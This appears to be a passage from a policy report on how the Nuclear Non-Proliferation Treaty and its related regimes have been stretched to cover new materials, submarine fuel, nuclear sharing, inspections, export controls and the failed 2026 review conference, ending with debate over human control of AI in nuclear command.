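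The Board asked for reports on the legal, technical and financial consequences of its options. In September 1999 it put off a decision on americium but authorised a scheme to monitor neptunium, according to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1999* (2000). The agency began exchanging letters with the states concerned, which would voluntarily report on the neptunium they separated and exported. Inspectors could also check that a plant capable of separating neptunium was operating as the state had declared.

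The Board had concluded that neptunium posed a considerably lower risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically none at the time. Given that assessment, the voluntary scheme was reasonable. Both the scheme and a new legal category depended on states' consent, but sending letters to the few states with suitable plants took much less work than creating a category for everyone. In 2000, the parties to the NPT said they were satisfied with the decision.

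The IAEA now collects information on separated americium as well as neptunium, but the legal definition still covers neither metal. The arrangement's weakness is that a state could decline to exchange letters without breaking any rule, and the states most willing to report their neptunium are probably the ones that worry inspectors least.

### Fuel for submarines

A nuclear reactor lets a submarine stay under water for months. The reactor has a military use but is not an explosive device, so the NPT does not forbid non-nuclear-weapon states from having one. Article III requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, so paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1971, sets out a procedure for taking nuclear material out of safeguards while a state uses it for a permitted military purpose.

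A state that wants to exempt nuclear material from safeguards for military use has to tell the IAEA what it is doing and promise not to make weapons with the material. The two then agree on how long, or in what circumstances, safeguards will not apply. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets. Canada planned in 1987 to buy nuclear submarines but dropped the plan two years later, and for half a century no state used the exemption.

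In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership, under which Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. American and British naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. For planning purposes, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as a significant quantity, roughly the amount a first bomb might require. By outside estimates, the fuel in one submarine contains several times that amount. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days.

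The three governments say that Australia will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units, will not enrich uranium or reprocess the fuel, and will use paragraph 14 as its drafters intended. China objects that the drafters never had in mind a nuclear-weapon state handing over tonnes of weapon-grade uranium. It wants all the IAEA's members to consider the matter together, while Australia and its partners think Australia and the agency should settle it. Australia opened talks on an arrangement in 2023, and the IAEA's Director General has said the Board will receive the result.

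Brazil's case differs in both the fuel and the legal text. Brazil plans to make its own submarine fuel, enriched to below 20%, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb. Its safeguards agreement is with Argentina, the IAEA and a body that the two countries set up to inspect each other. In 1999, Brazil and the IAEA confirmed by an exchange of letters that this agreement also met Brazil's obligations under the NPT, so they didn't have to negotiate another. The agreement's clause on naval propulsion provides for "special procedures" instead of a suspension of safeguards, and Brazil proposed such procedures to the IAEA in 2022.

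The existing words allow a non-nuclear-weapon state to have a nuclear-powered submarine, but they are much less help with verification. Paragraph 14 does not make clear whether a state may keep inspectors away from the factory that makes the fuel as well as from the submarine that uses it. It also provides no method for confirming that uranium inside a reactor whose design is secret is still there. The details of the arrangement with Australia matter more than the general permission, because countries with less reassuring records may use the arrangement as a model.

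### Weapons stationed with allies

The longest of these disagreements is over American nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States keeps some in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, which are all non-nuclear-weapon states. American forces have custody of the weapons in peacetime, but allied aircrews train to use them and could be given authority to do so in a war. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, Hood (2026) examines whether this arrangement is compatible with Articles I and II, which forbid any transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, "directly, or indirectly".

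Much of the argument is about the word "transfer". It can mean moving something from one place to another, in which case the United States transferred a bomb whenever it flew one to Germany. It can also mean handing over possession or control, in which case a bomb under American guard has not been transferred. Critics add that Article I mentions transfers of weapons and transfers of control separately, so transferring a weapon must mean something other than transferring control. Hood finds this inconclusive, because the drafters may have wanted to cover a change of control with or without a change of place.

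The treaty's purpose does not settle the question either. Many parties say that an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons should not allow them to spread to five more countries. NATO governments answer that weapons spread only when another state gains control of them. The American government explained this reading to its allies before the treaty opened for signature, and the Soviet Union knew of it and did not challenge it. In 1975, when the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, the review conference declared by consensus that all parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II.

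A lawyer for NATO could rely heavily on that declaration. Hayashi, another legal scholar, concluded in 2021 that the treaty permits nuclear sharing. Hood reviewed the negotiating records and later practice and disagrees, finding that the parties held different views in 1968 and have never resolved them. Hood thinks the text supports either side on stationing, training and joint planning.

The United States has argued that the NPT would no longer apply once a war began, so its allies could then lawfully take control of the weapons. Hood firmly concludes that nothing in the treaty supports this. The right to withdraw is meant for a party whose supreme interests are in jeopardy, and that right would make little sense if war ended the treaty anyway.

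For decades the dispute did little harm to the United States and its allies, because they had the weapons where they wanted them and no court or conference could order their removal. In 2023 Russia announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. President Putin justified the decision by pointing to American practice and said that Russia would do the same "without violating our obligations". NATO governments found it hard to call the Russian deployment a breach without condemning their own, because Russia could rely on the same reading of the treaty that they did.

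### When an interpretation is enough

Governments can probably interpret a treaty to cover a new technology, by a consensus decision at a review conference, instead of amending it if the parties want the same outcome, the treaty's words are broad enough to include that outcome, and no one will need a new power to inspect. The table applies these three conditions to the nuclear cases.

| Case | Do the parties want the same outcome? | Are the words broad enough? | Is a new inspection power needed? |
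|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful explosions | Yes, by 2000 | Just about | No |
| Laser fusion experiments | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Fusion power stations | Not yet known | Not for inspection | Probably |
| Neptunium and americium | Mostly | No, the materials are on a closed list unless the Board adds them | Yes |
| Submarine fuel | No | Yes | Yes, or at least a new method |
| Weapons stationed with allies | No | Yes, for both sides | No |

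Whether a treaty's existing words can cover a new technology depends mostly on whether governments have shared interests. Governments that do can accept a strained reading, as they did with Article V. When their interests differ, broad wording makes the disagreement worse because each side can read its own policy into it. The need for inspection limits reinterpretation more strictly, because inspectors need a right of entry that the site's owner has accepted, and agreeing on the meaning of "device" or "transfer" does not create one. Governments learned this in the 1990s and wrote the Additional Protocol.

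The same questions would apply to an AI agreement that limited "training" without mentioning post-training. The word is broad enough to include post-training, but developers might do that work in smaller data centres that the agreement does not open to inspectors. The parties would then have to negotiate access as well as agree on what "training" means.

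## Adding inspections and export controls outside the treaty

Since the 1990s, governments have given inspectors broader access through new agreements with the IAEA, and countries that sell nuclear equipment have tightened their own rules on who may buy it. Neither step needed a vote to amend the treaty under Article VIII.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the country, but on routine inspections, inspectors go to the places where the state says it keeps that material, and leave cameras and seals there. These routine visits will not find a site that the state left out of its declaration. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American research group, points out that the inspections also don't extend to sites that support a nuclear programme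 but hold no nuclear material, such as a factory making centrifuges. Uranium mines are excluded too, because ore does not count as nuclear material.

Iraq took advantage of this gap in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb elsewhere on the same site and at other places the inspectors never saw. After Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search the whole country. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying huge magnets away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The magnets came from calutrons, machines that use a magnetic field to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but soon stopped enriching uranium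 with them because they were wasteful, so few people expected another country to build them.

A comprehensive agreement does let the IAEA ask for a special inspection somewhere else in the country. In February 1993 the agency asked North Korea for access to two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced for the first time that it would leave the NPT. Asking for a special inspection is close to making an accusation, and the agency has hardly ever asked for one.

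### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's staff divided their remedies by whether they needed new legal authority. Measures that the existing agreements allowed, such as taking swabs in places inspectors already visited, could begin at once. The rest went into the model Additional Protocol, which the Board of Governors approved in May 1997.

A state that adopts the protocol has to tell the IAEA about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also visit undeclared places to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and take samples to look for traces of nuclear work. The state may shield commercial secrets during a visit, but it has to give the inspectors another way to answer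 their question.

This access allows the IAEA to try to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use. Ordinary safeguards support only the narrower finding that the state has not diverted the material it declared. The evaluation can take years. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force.

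### Which states have joined

In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) counted 140 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The five nuclear-weapon states and India have their own versions of the protocol, which brings the total to 146.

States adopted the protocol fairly quickly at first and then more slowly. Australia brought the first one into force in December 1997, seven months after the Board approved the model. According to Harvey, 91 states had one by May 2009, and the next 55 took 17 years. The United States had pushed hard for the protocol, but it signed its own in June 1998 and brought it into force only in January 2009, eleven years after Australia, according to the IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

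At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many of them have hardly anything to inspect, so the six below matter more.

| State | Position on the protocol | Nuclear activity of concern to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
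| Argentina | Has not signed | Has enrichment technology and exports research reactors |
| Brazil | Has not signed | Enriches uranium and plans a nuclear-powered submarine |
| Egypt | Has not signed | Is building its first nuclear power station |
| Iran | Signed in 2003 but never brought it into force | Holds highly enriched uranium that the IAEA cannot verify |
| Saudi Arabia | Has not signed | Plans power reactors and wants to enrich uranium |
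| Syria | Has not signed | Has not resolved questions about past nuclear work |

Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016, under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Iran had never brought the protocol into force, which would have made it legally binding, so it could end the extra inspections without leaving any treaty.

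### Whether to make the protocol obligatory

Governments that want to make the protocol obligatory argue from the purpose of Article III. The treaty's inspections are meant to show that states are not making nuclear weapons, but ordinary safeguards can't show that a state has no hidden programme. Before the 2010 review conference, according to Harvey, a group of governments including Australia, Canada and Sweden asked the conference to recognise the ordinary safeguards agreement and the protocol together as "the verification standard" under Article III. This was an attempt to reinterpret the treaty. If the parties had agreed by consensus, every non-nuclear-weapon state would have come under strong pressure to accept the wider inspections, and supporters could have argued that the treaty already required them.

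The Non-Aligned Movement and Brazil, which is not a member, opposed this. Brazil maintained that comprehensive agreements already give credible assurance that states are not diverting declared material. Brazil also has secrets to protect, and in 2004 it refused to let inspectors see all parts of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. The two sides had to work out a compromise.

Some governments support the protocol but object to making it mandatory. South Africa has had a protocol since 2002 and wants every state to adopt one, but maintains that the decision should remain voluntary, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. A draft final document for a review conference similarly called adopting a protocol "the sovereign decision of any State", but described the protocol as a legal obligation once in force.

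The opponents seem to be right about the law. If Article III had already required the wider inspections, the IAEA would not have needed a separate agreement with each state to carry them out. But Brazil's assurance is about declared material, and Iraq did its enrichment work at sites it had not declared. Inspectors need something like the protocol to detect such work.

The same governments could also press for the protocol without a consensus of all the parties, by refusing to sell nuclear technology to countries that had not adopted it. Some wanted this condition for all new nuclear supply, while France suggested it only for equipment to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

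### Lawful technology that can lead to a bomb

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. About 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, which can. Enrichment removes the unwanted atoms, and most of that work comes early:

- Removing 860 of the unwanted atoms leaves 7 in 140, or 5%, which is enough for most power reactors.
- Removing another 105 leaves 7 in 35, or 20%.
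- Removing about 27 more leaves 7 in 8, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer.

A country that enriches uranium to 5% for its power stations has already done most of the work towards weapons-grade material, and it can use the same centrifuges for the rest. Plutonium presents a similar problem because it forms in any uranium-fuelled reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or a bomb. Non-nuclear-weapon states may own enrichment and reprocessing plants as long as they accept safeguards, and they can leave the NPT on three months' notice.

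Controlling enrichment and plutonium separation became more urgent in 2003 and early 2004, when Iran's secret enrichment work came to light and American officials then revealed that a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that countries should enrich uranium and separate plutonium only in plants under multinational control. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed instead that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, should refuse to sell equipment for either process to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. States that gave up the technology would be assured of fuel at a reasonable price.

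ElBaradei's plan would eventually have restricted countries that already had such plants, while Bush's would have left those countries alone and denied the technology to newcomers. In February 2005, an expert group appointed by ElBaradei set out five options, ranging from better guarantees of fuel supply to shared ownership of plants. ElBaradei also called for a five-year pause in building new plants. The review conference that May ended without agreed conclusions.

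Most of the resistance rested on the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV. Harvey records that the Non-Aligned Movement later rejected "in principle" any attempt to discourage particular peaceful activities on the grounds that others thought them sensitive. Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues note in *Nuclear Collisions* that many states believe such limits flatly contradict the treaty and damage one of the main benefits they got by joining. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has long replied that Article IV includes no right to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

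Article IV mentions neither technology by name. It protects the "production" of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and making reactor fuel is a natural part of that, so the American reading looks strained when applied to a plant that a country builds for itself. A country that wants to buy a plant has a weaker claim, because Article IV promises the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment, and a supplier can plausibly answer that some exchanges are too dangerous to be possible. This is one reason governments made more progress with export rules than with a general prohibition.

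Another approach was to remove the reason for building an enrichment plant. A country that fears a political cut-off of its fuel supply has a good argument for enriching its own uranium, so several governments offered guarantees or reserves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, promised $50 million for a fuel bank owned by the IAEA if member states would contribute another $100 million. They did so by March 2009, but in June developing countries led by India would not let the IAEA's Board proceed because they feared for their right to the technology. The Board approved the bank in December 2010, and its uranium reached Kazakhstan in 2019. States can use the bank without renouncing enrichment, which made it acceptable to them but also means that it restricts nobody.

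### How suppliers change their rules

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 members follow common guidelines, which are not legally binding, and keep two lists of goods. One covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and the other covers items that also have ordinary uses, such as precision machine tools. Members added the second list in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of what it needed for its nuclear program as ordinary industrial equipment. An older body, the Zangger Committee, keeps a similar but narrower list of equipment that suppliers may export only under safeguards, as Article III of the treaty requires.

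To change a list, a member proposes new wording and technical experts from the other members examine it. If all the members agree, they adopt the change and write to the IAEA, which publishes the new version. Each government then changes its own export regulations, usually without a vote in parliament. After a three-year review of both lists, the group agreed on 54 changes at one meeting in June 2013.

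Every member can block a change, so the group has 48 vetoes, compared with 34 for an NPT amendment. It has still revised its lists many times. The members are all exporters or potential exporters of nuclear goods, and most of them give up little by accepting a tighter description of a pump or a valve. If a change goes wrong, they can revise it again. The number of vetoes therefore matters less than how much members give up by agreeing.

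The group moved much more slowly when a change would seriously disadvantage some members. Bush's 2004 proposal to ban supply never won consensus, because several members wanted to keep the option of enriching uranium themselves. In 2011, after seven years of discussion, the group settled on conditions for buyers instead. The guidelines say a supplier should authorise exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Until then, the buyer may rely on other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA's Board, including a regional arrangement. That exception suited Argentina and Brazil, which belong to the group and inspect each other.

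The group can also loosen its rules. In 1992 its members agreed not to supply reactors or fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that kept some of its nuclear plants closed to inspectors. That rule shut out India, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. In September 2008 the United States, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and others persuaded the group to exempt India. This decision by 45 governments gave India access to foreign reactors and fuel, which is a large part of the practical benefit of recognition. Harvey points out that imported fuel for power stations would let India make bomb material faster, and that Pakistan had already committed to expanding its own production.

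### The Saudi agreement of 2026

In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require an Additional Protocol. The two countries will spend two years studying whether to enrich uranium there. If they go ahead with American technology, enrichment will be limited to 5%, or up to 20% after a second study. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that the country would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did.

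The two governments drafted a separate safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out in place of the protocol. It uses the protocol's notice periods of 24 hours and two hours, but applies only to sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association finds that it would probably not give inspectors access to undeclared sites, and that it might not cover uranium mining that Saudi Arabia does alone. Inspectors could therefore miss a hidden plant like Iraq's.

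The arrangement still gives inspectors more access than they have now, since Saudi Arabia otherwise accepts only ordinary safeguards. Supporters add that Russia or China might sell the technology with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association answers that both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the group's condition applies to them too, and that neither has supplied such technology to Saudi Arabia so far.

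In September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi called the protocol the "ideal setup" but welcomed the additional powers in the Saudi arrangement, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). In November he called the outcome "very satisfactory". The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* notes that Grossi was then a candidate for UN secretary-general and needed the United States at least not to oppose him. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the deal to take effect in December.

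The agreement does not yet break the suppliers' guidelines, because the United States has not transferred any enrichment technology. If it does, it could cite the exception for other safeguards approved by the Board. But the exception's wording, "pending this", implies that a protocol will follow, and Saudi Arabia has not promised one. The United States pushed for the condition in 2011, but the guidelines are not legally binding, so no other member can force it to comply.

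### Drones under the missile rules

Suppliers' lists can also go out of date because members cannot agree to change them. In 1987 seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members and, like the suppliers' group, works by consensus and has no legal force. Its strictest category covers rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members promised to apply a "strong presumption" against exporting these.

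In 1987 an uncrewed aircraft of that size was most likely a cruise missile. By the 2010s it could also be a surveillance or attack drone that returned after each mission, and many governments wanted to buy one. The American Reaper is far above both thresholds, so it fell into the strictest category. China, which is not a member of the regime, sold armed drones to several countries in the Middle East, some of them American partners.

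The United States proposed moving slower drones into the regime's less restrictive category, where members judge each sale on its merits. It argued that a slow aircraft is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon. After more than two years of talks without consensus, the United States announced in July 2020 that it would apply the change by itself, to drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour. In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed more flexibility for exports of missile technology to close partners. That September the Trump administration went further on drones and said it would review sales of large ones like sales of crewed military aircraft.

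The regime's text still places large drones in the strictest category and mentions reconnaissance drones by name. The American policy is hard to reconcile with that text, but it broke no treaty, since the guidelines leave export decisions to each government. The reasoning about slow aircraft was sensible. But the policy makes the regime less valuable as a common rule, because Russia, also a member, can now decide for itself which of its own missiles the old figures no longer fit.

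### States that had no say

Only exporting countries need to agree to an export rule, so it is quicker to adopt than a treaty amendment. But most of the countries it affects take no part in the decision. About three quarters of the NPT's parties do not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Miller and colleagues report bitter resentment of stronger export controls among these states, many of which already see the treaty as one-sided.

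This resentment weakens export controls, which work best when every country that could supply or tranship a part enforces them. The Khan network had some of its centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the suppliers' group. As more countries learn to make advanced equipment, the original suppliers need more help from governments they did not consult.

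The UN Security Council tried to close this gap in April 2004. In Resolution 1540, its fifteen members required every country in the UN to adopt and enforce export controls on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No state had to ratify the resolution, and it immediately bound governments that had never joined the NPT. But the Council could not write or enforce each country's laws. In 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the American government's assessment of the Saudi agreement found that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations".

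## Winning consent from states that think the treaty unfair

Resentment of the suppliers' rules is part of a broader problem. Almost every government in the NPT wants as few countries as possible to have nuclear weapons, yet many refuse wider inspections and oppose limits on enrichment. Miller and colleagues treat this as a puzzle, because a state that has given up nuclear weapons should welcome anything that makes its neighbours less likely to get them.

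### What each side thinks it agreed to

They answer that governments disagree about what the treaty is for. Officials in the United States and most other Western countries see it mainly as a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. They regard the promises on disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy as secondary, and one conservative American analyst called those promises "subordinate clauses". Most non-nuclear-weapon states give all three aims equal weight.

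People who hold these two views want different reforms. Western officials, citing North Korea and Iran, want the IAEA to have more powers and states that cheat to be punished. Diplomats from the Non-Aligned Movement think the powerful states should keep their existing promises before anyone else makes new ones. They point to the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear powers, and to India, which can now buy reactor fuel without having joined the treaty.

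Many governments also suspect that the United States uses the rules against countries it dislikes. Critics of the India exemption compared India with Iran. India had tested nuclear weapons and chose which of its plants to open to inspectors, while Iran was an original member of the treaty that sanctions had largely cut off from nuclear trade. The comparison leaves out that Iran had hidden nuclear work from the IAEA for nearly two decades, in breach of its safeguards agreement, while India had no NPT duties to breach. But a government that Washington was pressing to accept the Additional Protocol could reasonably wonder what it gained from membership.

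Arab governments have a more specific complaint. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution had almost no effect. Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, is outside the NPT and accepted no duty under the resolution. An Egyptian ambassador said Arab states felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". In 2009 the Arab League told the other parties that many states would not accept new commitments while the resolution was not being carried out. This is unusually direct evidence for Miller and colleagues' account, because the governments themselves linked their refusal to the grievance.

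### The promise to disarm

The oldest grievance is about Article VI, and it grew after the 1995 extension. Until then, non-nuclear-weapon states could threaten to let the treaty lapse. Now much of their remaining leverage comes from refusing new duties. Hanson (2026) writes in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that some of these states came under pressure to accept the extension without a vote and have since regretted it.

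The five nuclear-weapon states made further promises at later conferences. In 2000 they gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as part of a thirteen-step programme, and in 2010 they agreed to a 64-point action plan. Much of this has not happened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that China has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) quotes the American delegation's closing words at the 2026 review conference: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

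The five nuclear-weapon states can partly defend their record on disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled many of theirs, and Article VI sets no deadline. But the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty to negotiate includes a duty to reach a result. The five states' defence was stronger in 1995, when the two largest arsenals were shrinking fast, than it is now.

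### How far a common interest goes

Supporters of stronger rules reply that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons benefits everyone. Hanson, a harsh critic of the five nuclear-weapon states, accepts that the other parties benefit too. A country without a bomb has good reason to fear a neighbour that is building one. The American political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument Miller and colleagues discuss, adds that Article VI binds all the parties. The five will not disarm while other countries might be arming, so a state that accepts stricter inspections helps to fulfil its own disarmament duty.

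This common interest explains the treaty's membership very well. Only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving. It also helps explain why so many states have adopted the Additional Protocol, including members of the Non-Aligned Movement such as Indonesia and South Africa, whose anger about disarmament could have led them to refuse.

A common interest is less useful for predicting who will accept a particular new duty. A state benefits from a world with few nuclear powers whether or not it opens its own factories to inspectors. Opening them takes staff and may expose commercial secrets, while its own signature hardly changes the chance that a country on another continent will build a bomb. A government can therefore support the aim, decline the duty and hold out for something in exchange. The grievances indicate what it might want, and it can cite them as a respectable reason to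 refuse.

Complaints about unfairness can also be a pretext. Brazil complains about disarmament, but it also has centrifuge designs to protect and would probably be wary of inspectors even if the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had disarmed. Outsiders often can't tell how much of a refusal is based on principle. Someone negotiating with Brazil would do well to offer protection for its designs as well as progress on disarmament.

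### How a review conference decides

Article VIII, which sets out the amendment procedure, also provides for conferences to review how the treaty is working. Potter and Bidgood (2025), in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, explain that delegates usually meet for two weeks in each of the three preceding years to prepare, and then for four weeks at the conference itself. They try to agree on a final document that assesses the past five years and sets out what the parties should do next.

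A final document has little legal force. According to Miller and colleagues, when other parties complained in 2010 that the India deal contradicted earlier conference decisions, the United States replied that those decisions were not legally binding.

By custom, the conference adopts the document by consensus, meaning that no delegation formally objects. This gives every delegation present a veto, whereas only 34 states can veto an amendment. Potter and Bidgood point out that the rules of procedure have explicitly allowed votes on matters of substance since 1975. Such votes require a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, but no conference has ever adopted its final document by vote.

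The five nuclear-weapon states would hardly welcome deciding by vote, since the other parties could outnumber them on disarmament. Consensus also gives a final document most of its value as an interpretation of the treaty. The parties could settle the meaning of Article V in 2000 because nobody at the conference objected. If two thirds had outvoted the rest, the losing states could have said they had never agreed to that reading.

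Consensus has always been hard to get. Of the eleven conferences so far, only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 produced an agreed final document reviewing the whole treaty. The last three failed, the first time three in a row have done so.

### The failures of 2015 and 2022

The 2010 conference succeeded partly because it promised Arab states a meeting in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. That meeting never took place. In 2015 the draft final document set a new deadline for it, and the United States, supported by the United Kingdom and Canada, refused to accept a date that Israel had not agreed to.

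Supporters of the zone then went to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In 2018 the Assembly called for a conference on the zone, and regional governments have met regularly since 2019. Israel has not attended, so the meetings have brought the zone no closer.

In 2022 the dispute was about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, which Russian troops had seized that March. The draft expressed "grave concern" about military activity near Ukrainian plants and about Ukraine's loss of control over them. Russia blocked the draft. Its delegate called some paragraphs "blatantly political" and said other countries had objections too, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Adoption at UN of Nuclear Disarmament Text* (2022).

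In both years, a nuclear-weapon state did the most to prevent agreement, to protect itself or a close partner. The countries with the most grievances about disarmament were mostly ready to accept the text.

### Four weeks in New York in 2026

The next conference opened on 27 April 2026, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in 2026. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, hoped to avoid a third failure by writing a short draft early. The unsuccessful 2022 document had run to 289 paragraphs (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). Viet circulated 13 pages on 6 May, which left more than two weeks for negotiation. In the last week he invited delegations to comment on the third version from beginning to end, but he gave up this method because they were still on the preamble after two full sessions.

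Viet then removed most of what delegations could not agree on. His fifth and final draft, circulated around midnight at the start of 22 May, was eight pages long. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that it dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. It also dropped a paragraph on nuclear weapons stationed with allies.

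The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about a great deal but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. In the final version, the parties would have "recalled" earlier promises that they had previously "reaffirmed", and "called on" the five to act instead of "urging" them. The United States tried to remove support for the test ban treaty, but a large majority of the other parties kept it in.

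The wording on Iran and on AI changed with almost every draft. The table shows the changes as described in two Arms Control Association accounts, *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) and *Into the Final Week*, and two commentaries by Hassan Elbahtimy, *One Day To Go* (2026) and *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026).

| Draft | Iran | AI and human control |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Criticism of Iran's safeguards record, and concern about attacks on its nuclear sites | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times |
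| 13 May | Support for a diplomatic solution, with no mention of attacks on Iran | AI added by name as a risk |
| By 18 May | Support for a diplomatic solution | "Full and effective" human control, and measures to reduce the risks of AI |
| 21 May | A statement that Iran can never have nuclear weapons | Only "discussions on risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
| 22 May | The same statement, in brackets to mark it as unsettled | The same |

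The disputed sentence said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". This went further than Article II, which already forbids Iran to acquire them, because parties have a right to withdraw from the treaty and "never" makes no allowance for withdrawal. The draft also singled out Iran. The American delegation insisted on keeping the reference, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded sites.

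Viet could have put the draft forward and made any objector block it in public. The objector would presumably have been Iran if he kept the reference to Iran, and the United States if he removed it. On the evening of 22 May he announced that he would not put the draft forward, because the conference could not agree on it. He told reporters afterwards that "no one blocked consensus", and that he had wanted to stay neutral.

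The United States said it had been ready to accept the final draft and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. It then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Japan supported the proposal, but Russia and China opposed breaking up the package, and the proposal also failed for lack of consensus.

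Observers disagree about how much the Iran paragraph explains the conference's failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Sethi and Samudra blame rifts among the parties that have been widening for decades. Viet called the paragraph "a very important reason" but mentioned difficulties elsewhere in the text. Elbahtimy, who followed the last day in New York, found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the diluted document passed. The Iran paragraph stopped the document, and few governments were willing to fight for it because it had lost its disarmament commitments.

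### Keeping AI out of the decision to launch

The proposals on AI concerned nuclear command, control and communications, the system of sensors, computers, links and people through which a leader learns of an attack and can order a launch. Armed forces are adopting AI quickly. Many governments fear that software could end up deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, or that a leader with only minutes to decide would approve whatever a machine recommended.

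Human control had wide support at the conference. Sethi and Samudra list the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary, and Viet dropped it from the draft of 21 May. According to Rauf, only Russia opposed the language on AI in nuclear command.

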